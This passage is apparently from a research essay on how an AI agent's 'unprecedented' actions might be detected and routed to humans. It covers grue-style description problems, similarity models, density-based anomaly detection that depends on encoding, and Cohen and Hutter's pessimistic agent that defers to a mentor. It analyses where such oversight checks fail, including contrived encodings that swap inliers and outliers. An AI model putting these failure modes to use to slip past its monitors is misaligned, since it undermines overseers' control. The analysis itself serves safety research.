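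Frank Jackson, Peter Godfrey-Smith and others try to answer Goodman by asking what would have happened otherwise. If the agent had waited two days before deleting a temporary folder on 29 September, it would still have deleted a temporary folder, but the deletion would no longer have been temparchival. One objection is that this answer begs the question, because a defender of grue can simply claim the reverse. Warren (2021) argues that the objection fails. His view seems plausible for files, since waiting two days does not turn a temporary folder into an archive. But people know this because they know how computers work, and the log of approved commands does not contain that knowledge.

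Even if the grue problem were completely solved, the firm would still have to choose between descriptions. "Uses `rm`" and "uses `rm` in `/srv`" are both ordinary descriptions that mention no dates, yet the archive deletion is allowed under one and blocked under the other. Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) treats grue and the ugly duckling as examples of the same dependence on logic and language, and proves a general theorem that covers both.

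### Are some descriptions better than others?

David Lewis thought that some descriptions are objectively better than others. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), he accepted that there is a property for every set of things, however miscellaneous, but held that only a small minority are natural. Things that share a natural property really resemble each other. The perfectly natural properties are those that physicists look for in fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of these.

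If Lewis is right, descriptions have an objective ranking, and "temparchival" presumably ranks below "temporary" because its definition is longer. This would answer Watanabe and Goodman, but it would not help the firm much. Nobody can write out a definition of "record" in terms of mass and charge. Deleting a temporary folder is also physically much the same as deleting an archive folder, and whether a file is the only copy depends on what is on every other disk. "Destroys the only copy" therefore probably ranks below descriptions that ignore the loss, so a natural description need not predict harm.

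In "Natural Kinds", Quine (1969) gives a less metaphysical answer. He says we expect the next emerald to be green because two green emeralds are more similar than two grue ones would be if only one of the grue ones were green. Green emeralds form a kind, and a projectible predicate is true of all and only the members of a kind. But Quine admits that the general notions of similarity and kind have dubious scientific standing.

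Quine thought that natural selection partly explains why our sense of similarity works as well as it does, since animals that grouped things badly were more likely to die before they could reproduce. This may be a good reason to trust our sense of which berries look alike, but it is a poor reason to trust our sense of which commands do, because our ancestors never used commands. The commands `rm -r /srv/archive/tmp` and `rm -r /srv/archive /tmp` differ by a single space, but the second deletes the entire archive.

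Quine also suspects that if a predicate is projectible, its strict complement never is. If so, yes-or-no features are risky in a precedent log. Actions that destroy the only copy of a record may form a kind, but actions that don't, such as moving a file, checking the disk and emailing the payroll to a stranger, have little in common. Two hundred harmless actions in that leftover class provide very little evidence about the next one, even though the blocking rule treats them all as precedents for it.

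Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. A predicate is entrenched if people have often used it, or another predicate true of the same things, to make predictions they then tested. People have often used "green" this way, but not "grue". Goodman's ranking also reflects our habits, because it places entrenched predicates higher on the basis of how people have used them. He did not claim that these predicates match the structure of the world.

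Entrenchment easily rules out "temparchival". But administrators have long sorted commands both by name and by directory, and when equally entrenched predicates lead to conflicting predictions, Goodman's rules justify neither prediction. For an AI agent, the natural counterpart would be to ask someone. A harm that nobody has met before is a bigger problem, because people will not have used any description of it to make predictions, so ranking descriptions by past use would favour those that leave it out.

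### How people compare things

Psychologists have studied how people in fact judge similarity. Tversky represents each object as a set of features. If $A$ and $B$ are the features of objects $a$ and $b$, his contrast model gives their similarity as

$$S(a,b) = \lambda f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A \setminus B) - \beta f(B \setminus A),$$

where $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is, and $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights that are zero or more. Features that the objects share raise the score, and features that only one of them has lower it.

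Apply the model to the proposed archive deletion. It shares "deletes" with the approved temporary deletions and "archive" with the approved moves. Suppose, for simplicity, that "temporary" and "moves" are equally prominent and that the prominence of a set is the sum of the prominence of its members. Subtracting one score from the other leaves

$$(\lambda + \alpha)\,[f(\text{deletes}) - f(\text{archive})].$$

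The temporary deletions are the closer precedents if "deletes" is more prominent, and the moves are closer if "archive" is. In the formula, $f$ sets how prominent each feature is, but someone still has to choose $f$.

Tversky asked 40 students to list the features of twelve vehicles, from buses to sleds, and another 48 to rate how similar the vehicles were. A measure based on the number of shared and distinctive features had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings. The correlation rose to 0.87 when the measure also took into account how many students had mentioned each feature. People's judgements of similarity are therefore far from arbitrary, at least for everyday objects.

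Similarity judgments do, however, depend on what else is being compared. Tversky asked students which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. The students probably compared political systems in the first case and geography in the second. This shift was unusually large, as the average over twenty such pairs of sets was 9 percentage points. Still, a clerk asked for the closest precedent might give a different answer if one irrelevant entry on the screen changed.

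The order of comparison also matters. Of 69 students, 66 preferred to say that North Korea was similar to China rather than the reverse, and other students rated less prominent countries as more similar to prominent ones than the other way round. The contrast model can represent this asymmetry because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ may differ, whereas an ordinary distance is the same in both directions. A firm that cared only about what a new action adds could set $\beta$ to zero, but it would then miss dangerous omissions. For example, if the approved action was to copy a folder and then delete it, deleting the folder without copying it adds nothing.

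Tversky says that his axioms are meant to be "descriptive rather than prescriptive", and he assumes that the list of features has already been selected. *On the similarity of features* objects that people identify features by judging what is similar to what, so features cannot be the basic explanation of similarity. For example, someone has to judge whether emptying a file is similar enough to deleting it for both to share the feature "deletes".

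Medin and colleagues accept that similarity is very flexible, but think that the process of comparison fixes many of the respects in which things count as similar. They showed 24 students drawings that could be read in two ways, such as a shape with either three or four prongs. Each ambiguous drawing appeared next to one that clearly fitted one of the two readings. For each set of drawings, the students' lists contained an average of 15.75 descriptions that fitted the neighbouring figure and 4.86 that fitted the alternative. When the drawings were unambiguous, the students more often mentioned the features that set the two apart.

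This evidence answers the objection that similarity is an empty notion. *The role of similarity in categorization* also concludes that similarity is constrained enough to explain many categories at least in part. But people's similarity judgments can be systematic and yet a poor guide to danger, and they differ from person to person. Medin and colleagues cite a finding that novices sort physics problems by surface features, whereas experts sort them by the principles needed to solve them. A new clerk and an experienced administrator might likewise see different precedents in the same log.

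The experiment with the ambiguous drawings also suggests that when a rule sends a flagged action to a person, that person's judgment may depend on which precedent appears beside it. If the screen shows `rm -r /srv/archive/2019` next to the approved deletion of a temporary folder, the clerk may read it as more tidying up. Next to an approved move within the archive, the same command may look like the loss of a folder the firm has been careful to keep. Nobody in the experiment was judging commands, so this is only a guess, but the firm could easily test it by showing different clerks different precedents.

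## Can probability measure novelty without depending on the encoding?

A clerk's sense of similarity may shift with whatever else is on the screen, so a firm might prefer a rule that uses probability instead. The firm could fit a statistical model to the precedent log, which records what the agent usually does, and treat an action as unprecedented when it is improbable under the model. Much research on anomaly detection starts from this idea.

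### Probability and density

If the possible actions form a list, a model can give each one a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. Quantities that vary continuously need a probability density instead, because any exact value normally has probability zero. A density gives the probability per unit of length around each value. Suppose the firm's agent also crops photographs to squares, and let $x$ be the side of a square as a fraction of the longest side allowed. The chance that $x$ is exactly 0.9 is zero, but the chance that it lies between 0.90 and 0.91 is not.

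If the agent mostly makes large crops, the density might be $p(x) = 2x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. The probability of a side between 0.90 and 0.91 is then $0.91^2 - 0.90^2 = 0.0181$. Dividing by the interval's width, 0.01, gives 1.81, close to the density of 1.8 at $x = 0.9$. That density is not a probability, since no probability can exceed one. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues point out in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that a density yields a probability only when integrated over a region.

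Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, describe two common ways to find anomalies with a density. Density scoring, which Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994, has three steps:

1. Fit a density to the recorded data.
2. Choose a threshold so that most of the probability, say 95%, lies where the density is above it.
3. Flag any new point whose density is at or below the threshold.

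Infinitely many regions contain 95% of the probability. Density scoring picks the one where the density is highest, which is also the smallest such region in the chosen encoding.

In high dimensions, this can go wrong because the densest region may contain almost none of the data. Suppose we make 100 independent draws, each a one with probability 75% and a zero otherwise. The most probable sequence is all ones, which is about 850 billion times more probable than any particular sequence of 75 ones and 25 zeros. But sequences with about 75 ones are so numerous that we will almost certainly get one of them, and someone who saw 100 ones in a row would suspect a fault.

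A typicality test is meant to catch such cases. It computes the average log-density of normal data and flags a new point whose own log-density is too far from this average in either direction. If $H = -\mathbb{E}[\log p(X)]$ is the entropy of the distribution, the test flags $x$ when

$$|\log p(x) + H| > \epsilon.$$

The typicality test would flag the run of 100 ones, which density scoring ranks as the most normal sequence. But information theorists defined typicality for long series of independent draws, and a detector usually has to evaluate one input at a time.

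### One distribution, three encodings

The firm could just as well describe a crop by its area, $x^2$, or by $x^4$, which is proportional to the time a program needs to compare every pixel with every other. Anyone who knows one of these numbers can work out the other two, so no encoding contains more information than another. But the density changes. If $f$ is the re-encoding, the change-of-variables formula gives

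$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

The derivative $f'(x)$ measures how much the re-encoding stretches the scale around $x$. Stretching spreads the same probability over a longer interval, so it lowers the density, while squeezing raises it. In several dimensions, the Jacobian determinant replaces the derivative and measures the change in volume.

| Encoding | Density | Small crop, $x = 0.1$ | Large crop, $x = 0.9$ |
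|---|---|---|---|
| Side, $x$ | $2x$ | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Area, $x^2$ | $2x / 2x = 1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Comparison time, $x^4$ | $2x / 4x^3 = 1/(2x^2)$ | 50 | 0.62 |

The small crop has one-ninth the probability density of the large crop in the first row and about eighty times its density in the last, even though the agent makes small crops exactly as often in both. Sides between 0.10 and 0.11 have a probability of 0.21% in every row, but their fourth powers range only from 0.0001 to about 0.000146, so the same probability is spread over an interval about 215 times narrower.

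If the firm flags the least dense fifth of all crops, it will flag sides below 0.447 when it measures side length and sides above 0.894 when it measures comparison time. The small crop is therefore an anomaly under the first measure and the large crop under the second. When the firm measures area, density scoring cannot rank crops at all. A typicality test does a little better with these two crops, since the small one is less typical under both side length and comparison time, but under area every crop is perfectly typical.

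Particle physicists face the same problem when they look for events that no theory predicts. Amram, Letizia and Kuusela (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning*, call it an inherent limitation of every method that looks for outliers in low-density regions. Such methods will miss a new particle if its events fall in a dense region of the chosen encoding, so Amram and colleagues advise physicists to choose the encoding with great care.

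### An encoding for every ranking

Le Lan and Dinh propose that, given unlimited data and a perfect model, a good detector's results should stay the same under any continuous, invertible re-encoding. They argue by analogy with classification that whether something is an anomaly should depend on the thing itself and not on its encoding. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after someone encrypts the file, and a perfect classifier could decrypt it and give the same label. A convenient encoding may help a program learn from few examples, but this advantage should disappear with unlimited data.

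Density scoring and typicality tests both violate the principle, and the violation can be as large as anyone likes. Proposition 1 in their article concerns any continuous score $s$ that stays above some positive number. If the density $p$ is positive everywhere on a convex region, there is an invertible re-encoding under which the density at each point equals its score. In one dimension the re-encoding is

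$$f(x) = \int_0^x \frac{p(t)}{s(t)}\,dt,$$

since its derivative is $p(x)/s(x)$, and dividing $p(x)$ by this leaves $s(x)$. Put in $p(t) = 2t$ and the score $s(t) = 1/(2t^2)$, and the integral is $x^4$, as in the last row of the table. With more dimensions, the same integral applied to one coordinate is enough, and the others can stay as they are. Encoding an action by a few meaningful quantities, such as the number of files it deletes, therefore doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the scale for each quantity.

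Requiring the encoded data to follow a fixed distribution, such as a standard bell curve, does not remove this freedom when there are at least two dimensions. By Proposition 2, for any inlier and any outlier, some continuous re-encoding swaps their densities while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

The proof first flattens the distribution so that its density is the same everywhere. It then draws a disc centred on the midpoint between the two points and rotates the disc's interior. The rotation is half a turn at the two points' distance from the centre and decreases to zero at the edge. This swaps the two points and preserves area, so the distribution stays flat. Finally, the proof undoes the flattening, which restores the original distribution with the two points swapped. The entropy is also unchanged, so the points also exchange their results on a typicality test.

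Such re-encodings are as contrived as "temparchival", and Le Lan and Dinh grant that engineers rarely alter features to mislead a detector. But engineers also rarely choose features with anomalies in mind. Camera makers tune sensors for other purposes, and people who assemble image collections shrink the images to a convenient size. The problem also arises with ordinary encodings, such as describing a crop by its side, area or running time.

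The article's example is a picture of 15,625 pixels, each described by three numbers. Almost all are black, with each number drawn evenly between 0 and 10. About one in a thousand is white, with each number between 255 and 256, and one in ten thousand is a very dark grey, with each number between 10 and 11. (The article prints the weight for white as $1001^{-3}$, but the densities it reports require $1/1001$.) A viewer would see about sixteen white dots on a black square and call them the anomalies. But the black pixels are spread over 1,000 times the volume of the white ones, so both have a density of about $10^{-3}$. The grey pixels have a density of $10^{-4}$. Density scoring and the typicality test therefore both flag only the grey pixels, which hardly anyone would notice.

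The grey pixels are the rarest, so the detector measured frequency correctly. People overlook them because they group dark grey with black. A detector could do the same by counting pixels in two classes, dark and white, but it would then be using the probabilities of classes that someone had to choose.

### Counting classes and comparing densities

Renaming the actions in a list of separate actions does not change their probabilities, so the change-of-variables formula does not apply. If `rm -r /tmp/build-0411` is one entry in 200, its frequency is 0.5% in any alphabet. The firm must still choose a partition, which determines which commands count as the same item. Suppose the log's forty deletions all name different folders, and another ten entries are the same nightly `mv` command. As exact strings, the `mv` command has a frequency of 5% and each deletion only 0.5%. If the firm instead counts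 all deletions of temporary folders as one item, that item has a frequency of 20%, four times that of the nightly move.

Le Lan and Dinh mention similar choices for text, such as how to split it into units, whether to reduce words to their dictionary forms, and which language to use. They still prefer probabilities of classes to densities, because a designer who picks the classes deliberately has at least stated an assumption.

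Frequencies cannot rank commands that have never occurred. As exact strings, `rm -r /srv/archive/2019` and a new deletion under `/tmp` both have a frequency of zero. A model may well give the `/tmp` deletion a higher probability, but only because that deletion shares features with logged commands. The firm would then be relying on similarity again, with the choice of features hidden in the model.

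Another option is to score a point by the ratio of two densities, $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p$ describes normal data and $q$ is a background distribution for where anomalies are likely. A re-encoding divides both densities by the same $|f'(x)|$, which cancels. *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (2026) concludes that, for the same reason, Bayesian inference does not depend on how the data are encoded. The Jacobian depends only on the data, so it is the same for every hypothesis.

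If the background is uniform over side lengths, the ratio is 0.2 for the small crop and 1.8 for the large one. When crops are described by comparison time instead, the background density becomes 250 for the small crop and about 0.34 for the large one. Dividing the densities 50 and 0.62 by these gives 0.2 and 1.8 again.

But the firm could equally well choose a background that is uniform over areas, which gives every crop a ratio of 1. If the background is uniform over comparison times, the ratios are 50 and 0.62. The three backgrounds reproduce the three rows of the table, so the firm still faces the same choice. Bishop had interpreted density scoring as a ratio with a uniform background. Researchers have since tried other backgrounds, including normal data blurred with noise, the distribution implied by a file-compression program, and a much broader collection of images. Each background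 is a guess about what anomalies look like, but choosing one makes the guess explicit.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that for essentially any test that reduces each input to a score, there are foreign distributions that it detects no better than chance, even if it has a perfect model of the normal data. For example, suppose the normal data form a round cloud of points whose density depends only on their distance from the centre. Reflecting the points from two opposite quarters of the plane into the other two leaves half the plane empty, but each point keeps its distance from the centre, and so its density under the original distribution. A test based on that density cannot tell the new points from the old ones.

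Physicists can sometimes learn a ratio from data instead of guessing it. Amram and colleagues describe training a classifier to distinguish two samples with the same background but different proportions of the unknown signal. The classifier comes close to the best possible ratio if there is enough signal, but learns only random differences between the samples if there is none. This need for signal is a serious obstacle for a conservative agent, which should prevent even the first disaster of a given kind. The firm has no sample of disasters, or even a sample that it knows contains a higher proportion of them.

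### The failures of image models

For some years the main evidence about density scoring was an awkward result from 2018. Nalisnick and colleagues at DeepMind trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow is a normalizing flow, a model that computes an exact density for any image with the change-of-variables formula. They then gave it photographs of house numbers from the SVHN collection and expected these to get low densities.

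Glow gave house numbers a higher density than the photographs it had trained on. The densities are reported in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density. New images from CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the average gap is about 3,300 bits per image. A model trained on pictures of clothes likewise gave 2.958 to new pictures of clothes and 1.833 to handwritten digits. Two other types of model failed in the same way. The failure did not occur in reverse, as a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images lower densities.

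In the original Glow, the Jacobian term accounted for the house numbers' advantage. But the failure persisted when the researchers rebuilt Glow so that this term was the same for every image, which means the other part of the score could also cause it.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, suggested that a model's typical set and its region of high density need not coincide. House numbers could then resemble the run of 100 ones, with a high density but little chance of ever turning up. A related explanation appeals to simplicity. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) observes that the foreign images with high scores tend to be simpler than the training images. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, set out the argument as an equation. If $P$ is the normal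 distribution, $Q$ the foreign one and $p_\theta$ the model, then

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] = D(Q\|p_\theta) - D(P\|p_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P).$$

The left side is the normal images' average advantage. $D$ measures how badly the model fits a distribution and is zero for a perfect fit. A perfect model of $P$ makes the second term on the right zero, but the advantage can still be negative if the normal images have much higher entropy than the foreign ones. The two $D$ terms are averages of log-ratios, so they are the same in every encoding. Re-encoding can affect the comparison by changing the difference between the entropies.

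The physicists' detectors show a similar asymmetry. Amram and colleagues report that a network trained to compress and rebuild ordinary jets, which are sprays of particles, flags the more complex jets from top quarks as anomalies, but one trained on top-quark jets does poorly at flagging ordinary ones.

Zhang and colleagues reject the idea that a perfect model would also fail on these images, and attribute the failure to errors in the models. A source of animal and vehicle photographs should never produce a house number, even in infinitely many draws, so its true density there should be zero. But a tiny error can make a model rank impossible images above normal ones. Suppose there are a million equally probable normal images and 10,000 impossible ones. A model that moves just 1% of the probability to the impossible images gives each of them a probability of $10^{-6}$ and leaves each normal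 image with $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$. It still produces a normal image 99% of the time, and its average log-probability on normal images falls by only about 0.01.

They also consider the typical set arbitrary. In the example of the 100 draws, someone could remove one sequence with 75 ones from the set and add the run of 100 ones. The new set is the same size and slightly more probable, but the run of ones now counts as normal. They think typicality tests succeed on images because the tests happen to compensate for the models' errors. An earlier paper, *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019), had also blamed poorly fitting models.

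One reply to Le Lan and Dinh is that re-encoding can reorder positive densities, but it cannot make a point with zero density overtake one with positive density. This is correct, so whether a point has zero density does not depend on the encoding. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even slight Gaussian noise to either collection of images would make its density positive everywhere. They also doubt that anomalies always have zero density under the distribution of normal data.

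The firm's case supports the doubters. Its log records commands that clerks approved, and a tired clerk might approve a ruinous one. A perfect model of the clerks' approvals would therefore give such a command a small positive probability. Even if the true probability were zero, 200 approvals would not be enough to show it.

Research from 2025 and 2026 has not settled the dispute. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reproduced the failure with Glow and found it most pronounced when the training images were more complex than the foreign ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) trained flows of various sizes on celebrity faces and found little association between how well they modelled faces and how well they detected images from CIFAR-10. It also reports that a diffusion transformer, a more recent type of image generator, can fail catastrophically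 at the task. These results suggest that better models may not solve the problem, but they don't refute Zhang and colleagues, who describe errors that hardly affect the usual measures of quality.

A typicality test works best when normal inputs have similar log-probabilities. But according to *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026), Guth and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of real images vary widely with their content. When they vary this much, a narrow band around the average will exclude many ordinary images, and a wide one will admit more foreign ones. Despite many proposed corrections, *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still treats the high scores of foreign images as a limit on the method.

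The failure seems much rarer outside images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, compared a flow with 13 other detectors on 47 collections of tabular data, such as rows of measurements. On average, the flow ranked a normal row above an anomalous one in about 86% of pairs, the best result of the 14 detectors. In an earlier image test they cite, Glow ranked CIFAR-10 images above house numbers in only 6.4% of pairs. They attribute the difference to tabular data having fewer features, usually under 100, and weaker correlations between them.

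Their definition makes the failure look somewhat rarer than it is, because it counts a reversed ranking only if most other detectors do clearly better. On one dataset, about yeast, the flow rated anomalies as more likely than normal rows more than half the time, but this did not count as a failure because most of the other detectors did the same. Still, the results are somewhat encouraging for a firm that describes each command by a dozen numbers, though they don't show which dozen to choose.

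Kim and Yoon tried to repair the image models by making foreign images more complex. Adding a little noise to only the house numbers let Glow separate them almost perfectly from CIFAR-10, but in real use the foreign images are not labeled. So they used a separate network, pretrained on a large image collection, to compare each new image with a memory bank of normal ones. The less similar the image was to its nearest match, the more noise they added before computing its density.

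This method ranked normal images above foreign ones on ten pairs of image collections. It performed about as well when the density model received only noise of the chosen strength, without the images. In that version, the density model can detect only how much noise it receives, so all its information about the image comes from the similarity score.

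## What do the proofs about conservative agents assume about how events are described?

A firm that measures novelty by density, frequency or distance has to choose an encoding first. Cohen and Hutter prove that an idealised agent, if it is pessimistic enough, will probably never be the first to cause a given event, even if its designers don't know how to describe that event. Their proof uses no similarity metric, but the strength of the guarantee for any particular event depends on the agent's prior, which is the set of probabilities it starts with for different accounts of the world.

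### Planning for the worst likely case

A world-model is a rule that takes a history and an action and returns probabilities for the next observation and reward. The agent starts with a countable set of world-models and gives each model $\nu$ a positive prior weight $w(\nu)$, with the weights adding up to one. After each step, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to the observation and reward that followed, then rescales the weights to get the posterior weights. Cohen and Hutter assume that the set includes the true world-model, $\mu$.

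The agent lists the models from most to least probable and stops once they cover more than a share $\beta$ of the posterior. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among the listed models:

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^\pi_\nu.$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the list, and $V^\pi_\nu$ is the expected reward from following policy $\pi$ if $\nu$ is true, with later rewards counting for less.

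Suppose the firm's agent has three models, with posterior weights of 90%, 8% and 2%, and can either delete a folder or move it to cheaper storage. Deleting is worth 0.9 under the most probable model and 0.1 under the next. Moving is worth 0.6 under both. Neither action is worth anything under the least probable model. An agent that averaged over the models would delete the folder, since deleting is worth 0.82 on average and moving 0.59. With $\beta = 0.95$, the pessimistic agent lists two models and moves the folder. With $\beta = 0.99$, it must list all three, so both actions have a worst case of zero.

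The agent defers to its mentor when every policy has a worst-case value of zero. It also draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random from its posteriors, calculates the reward the mentor would earn, and defers if that exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent relies on deferring to learn about actions it would not try itself. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and that its probability of deferring approaches zero.

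### A model in which the rewards stop

Cohen and Hutter define an event $E$ as a set of histories that each end in an action. The event happens at step $t$ if the history so far, followed by $a_t$, belongs to the set. "The agent deletes something from the archive" is an event. So is "the agent deletes something from the archive after the auditors asked it not to", because the history includes the auditors' request. Each event divides these histories into two classes, so it is the same kind of partition that the firm could not choose between. The theorem applies to a vast number of these partitions at once.

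The proof uses a model $\mu_E$ that matches the true model $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Until $E$ happens, the two models make identical predictions, so no observation can change the ratio of their weights from its initial value, $c_E = w(\mu_E)/w(\mu)$.

If the posterior weight of $\mu_E$ is above $1-\beta$, the agent's list must include $\mu_E$, because the models left off the list have a combined weight below $1-\beta$. Any policy whose next action would cause $E$ then has a worst case of zero. The agent will prefer a policy with a positive worst case if one exists and will otherwise defer, so it does not cause $E$ itself in either case.

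This argument can fail only if the evidence misleads the agent so badly about the true model that the weight of $\mu_E$ falls to $1-\beta$ or below. Such a fall is unlikely. The inverse of the true model's posterior weight is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. Nobody can expect to profit by betting on a martingale, so the probability that it ever grows by a factor of $c$ is at most $1/c$. For the argument to fail, it would have to grow by a factor of $c_E w(\mu)/(1-\beta)$. Therefore

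$$P(\text{the agent is the first to cause } E) \le \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

The denominator is the prior weight of $\mu_E$, so the bound is small if the agent initially gave this disaster model much more weight than the share of the posterior it may ignore.

The theorem does not cover events that the mentor causes. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin at every step, and heads earns a reward of 1 and tails a reward of ½. However pessimistic the agent is, it comes to choose heads more than half the time, so someone watching the results will eventually be 99% certain that the coin is biased. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would probably never become that certain. By the theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not cause the observer to reach 99% certainty, so the mentor must do so with one more fair toss. Similarly, an agent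 might do most of the damage in a gradual harm and leave a clerk to complete it with a routine command.

### What each bit of description costs

Cohen and Hutter allow any prior that gives every model some weight. Suppose, as an addition to their theorem, that a model's prior weight halves with each extra bit in its program. Let $K(E)$ be the description length of $E$, which is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that tells whether a history belongs to $E$. One program for $\mu_E$ consists of the program for $\mu$, a test for $E$ and a few instructions that connect them. Ignoring the connecting instructions, $c_E$ is about $2^{-K(E)}$, and the bound becomes

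$$\frac{(1-\beta)\,2^{K(E)}}{w(\mu)}.$$

Each additional bit doubles it. The table uses $1-\beta = 10^{-9}$ and $w(\mu) = 10^{-3}$, and its last column shows how small $1-\beta$ would have to be to keep the bound at 0.001.

| Description length of the event | Bound on the chance that the agent causes it first | $1-\beta$ needed for a bound of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 0.001 | $10^{-9}$ |
| 20 bits | 1.05 | $10^{-12}$ |
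| 30 bits | About 1,000 | $9 \times 10^{-16}$ |
| 40 bits | About 1,000,000 | $9 \times 10^{-19}$ |

A probability bound above one is vacuous, so even at 99.9999999% pessimism, this version of the theorem guarantees nothing about events that take 20 bits or more to describe. At eight bits per character, even the text `rm -r` takes 40 bits. The agent may still avoid such events for other reasons.

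The assumed $w(\mu)$ is also generous. If weights halve with each bit, a program with a weight of $10^{-3}$ is about ten bits long, which is too short to describe a firm's computers. Before any training, the true model's length would make the bound far worse. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose the first $N$ actions and using the resulting posterior as the new prior, which could give the true model quite a large weight.

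The true model of the firm's computers must already represent files and copies in some form, so a test for "destroys the only copy of a record" could reuse that part of the program. The test might then add much less than $K(E)$ bits to the program for $\mu$, which would help the firm by making $c_E$ larger than $2^{-K(E)}$. How much larger depends on whether the model represents copies in a form that a short test can use.

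The theorem also restricts events in two ways that depend on representation. A program must be able to recognise the event within certain limits on time and memory, so that a world-model can check for it at every step. The event must also depend only on the history. If an agent receives only the text of commands and their output, and that text is the same whether or not a backup exists, no event can distinguish the two cases. The closest available event is "this action probably destroys the only copy", as judged from the text.

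### Why contrived novelties do not freeze the agent

Every action is new under some description, which raises the question of why the agent doesn't always defer. Even "the agent deletes `/tmp/build-0412`" is an event with its own model, in which the rewards stop once the event happens.

For any given event, the designers can make the bound as small as they like by choosing a high enough $\beta$ below one, but no single $\beta$ works for every event. Whenever the agent acts without its mentor, it completes a history that has never occurred before, so it must cause some unprecedented events. At any step the agent has finitely many models, but there are infinitely many contrived events, so the prior has to give some novelties more weight than others. For example, it gives little weight to "temparchival" deletions if their definition is long in the language of the programs.

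Simple but pointless events can still be on the list, such as "the agent takes its millionth action". A model in which the rewards stop at that moment has a short program, and nothing the agent does can prevent the event. If the model is on the list at step 1,000,000, every action has a worst case of zero, so the agent defers to the mentor. The mentor acts and a positive reward arrives, so the agent can discard the model after asking one question.

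To prove that these alarms eventually end, Cohen and Hutter assume that every true reward is above some fixed positive number. They show that, with probability one, the listed models' predictions of what will happen under the agent's own policy converge to the truth. From then on, the policy's worst-case value is also positive, so the agent no longer defers on the grounds that all its options look worthless.

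"Eventually" may be a very long time. A short program can run for a huge number of steps before it halts, so "the step at which this program halts" is a brief description of a very distant step. No computable formula based on description length can give the time of the last simple clock event. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their performance results are only asymptotic, and that they know of no finite bounds for agents in such general environments. A stronger result is possible when the world has a finite number of fully observable states. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) cites an agent for such worlds that only repeats its mentor's past actions. Its total loss compared with ideal behaviour stays finite if the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action.

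### Changing the programming language

Description length depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem, a basic result in algorithmic information theory, limits how much. If $U$ and $V$ are two languages that can each express every program, then some constant $c_{UV}$ satisfies

$$|K_U(E) - K_V(E)| \le c_{UV} \quad \text{for every event } E.$$

The proof is to write an interpreter for $V$ in $U$ and put it in front of any program in $V$. The combined program runs in $U$ and is longer than the original only by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every event. The same argument works with $U$ and $V$ swapped.

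This is enough for results about the limit, because the failure bound for a given event still goes to zero in any language as $\beta$ approaches one. Very large differences in description length also remain after translation. If one event takes a million bits more to describe than another in $U$, and $c_{UV}$ is 10,000 bits, the first event also takes more bits in $V$.

But the theorem allows $c_{UV}$ to be large, and the constant appears in an exponent in the failure bound. Changing it by 30 bits changes the bound by a factor of about a billion, which is the difference between the first and last rows of the table. An interpreter for any ordinary programming language is far longer than 30 bits.

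Designers can also choose a language to suit a particular event. Suppose they define a new language in which the program "1" tests for temparchival deletions, and "0" followed by any program from the original language does what that program did. The temparchival test is now one bit long, and no other test has grown by more than one bit. Designers can also make an event harder to describe by adding 30 bits to the start of every original program and using the shorter programs for other things. The invariance theorem holds for all these languages. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) use the same kind of prior for an agent that imitates a person in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, and say there are no clear criteria for choosing the language.

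The firm could use this freedom to choose a language with short words for files, copies, backups and customers. These words would also shorten descriptions of dangers that nobody had considered, as long as a few of the words could be combined to describe them. But in a vocabulary of 1,024 equally long words, each word takes ten bits, so a two-word event such as "deletes archive" takes 20 bits, which is already too many for the agent in the table.

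### An imitator that expects a change

In Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, simple unprecedented events cause a problem for a different safety method. Developers often begin with a base policy that predicts what people would do, then train an agent to maximise reward while penalising it for departing from that policy. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

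$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\xi(x)},$$

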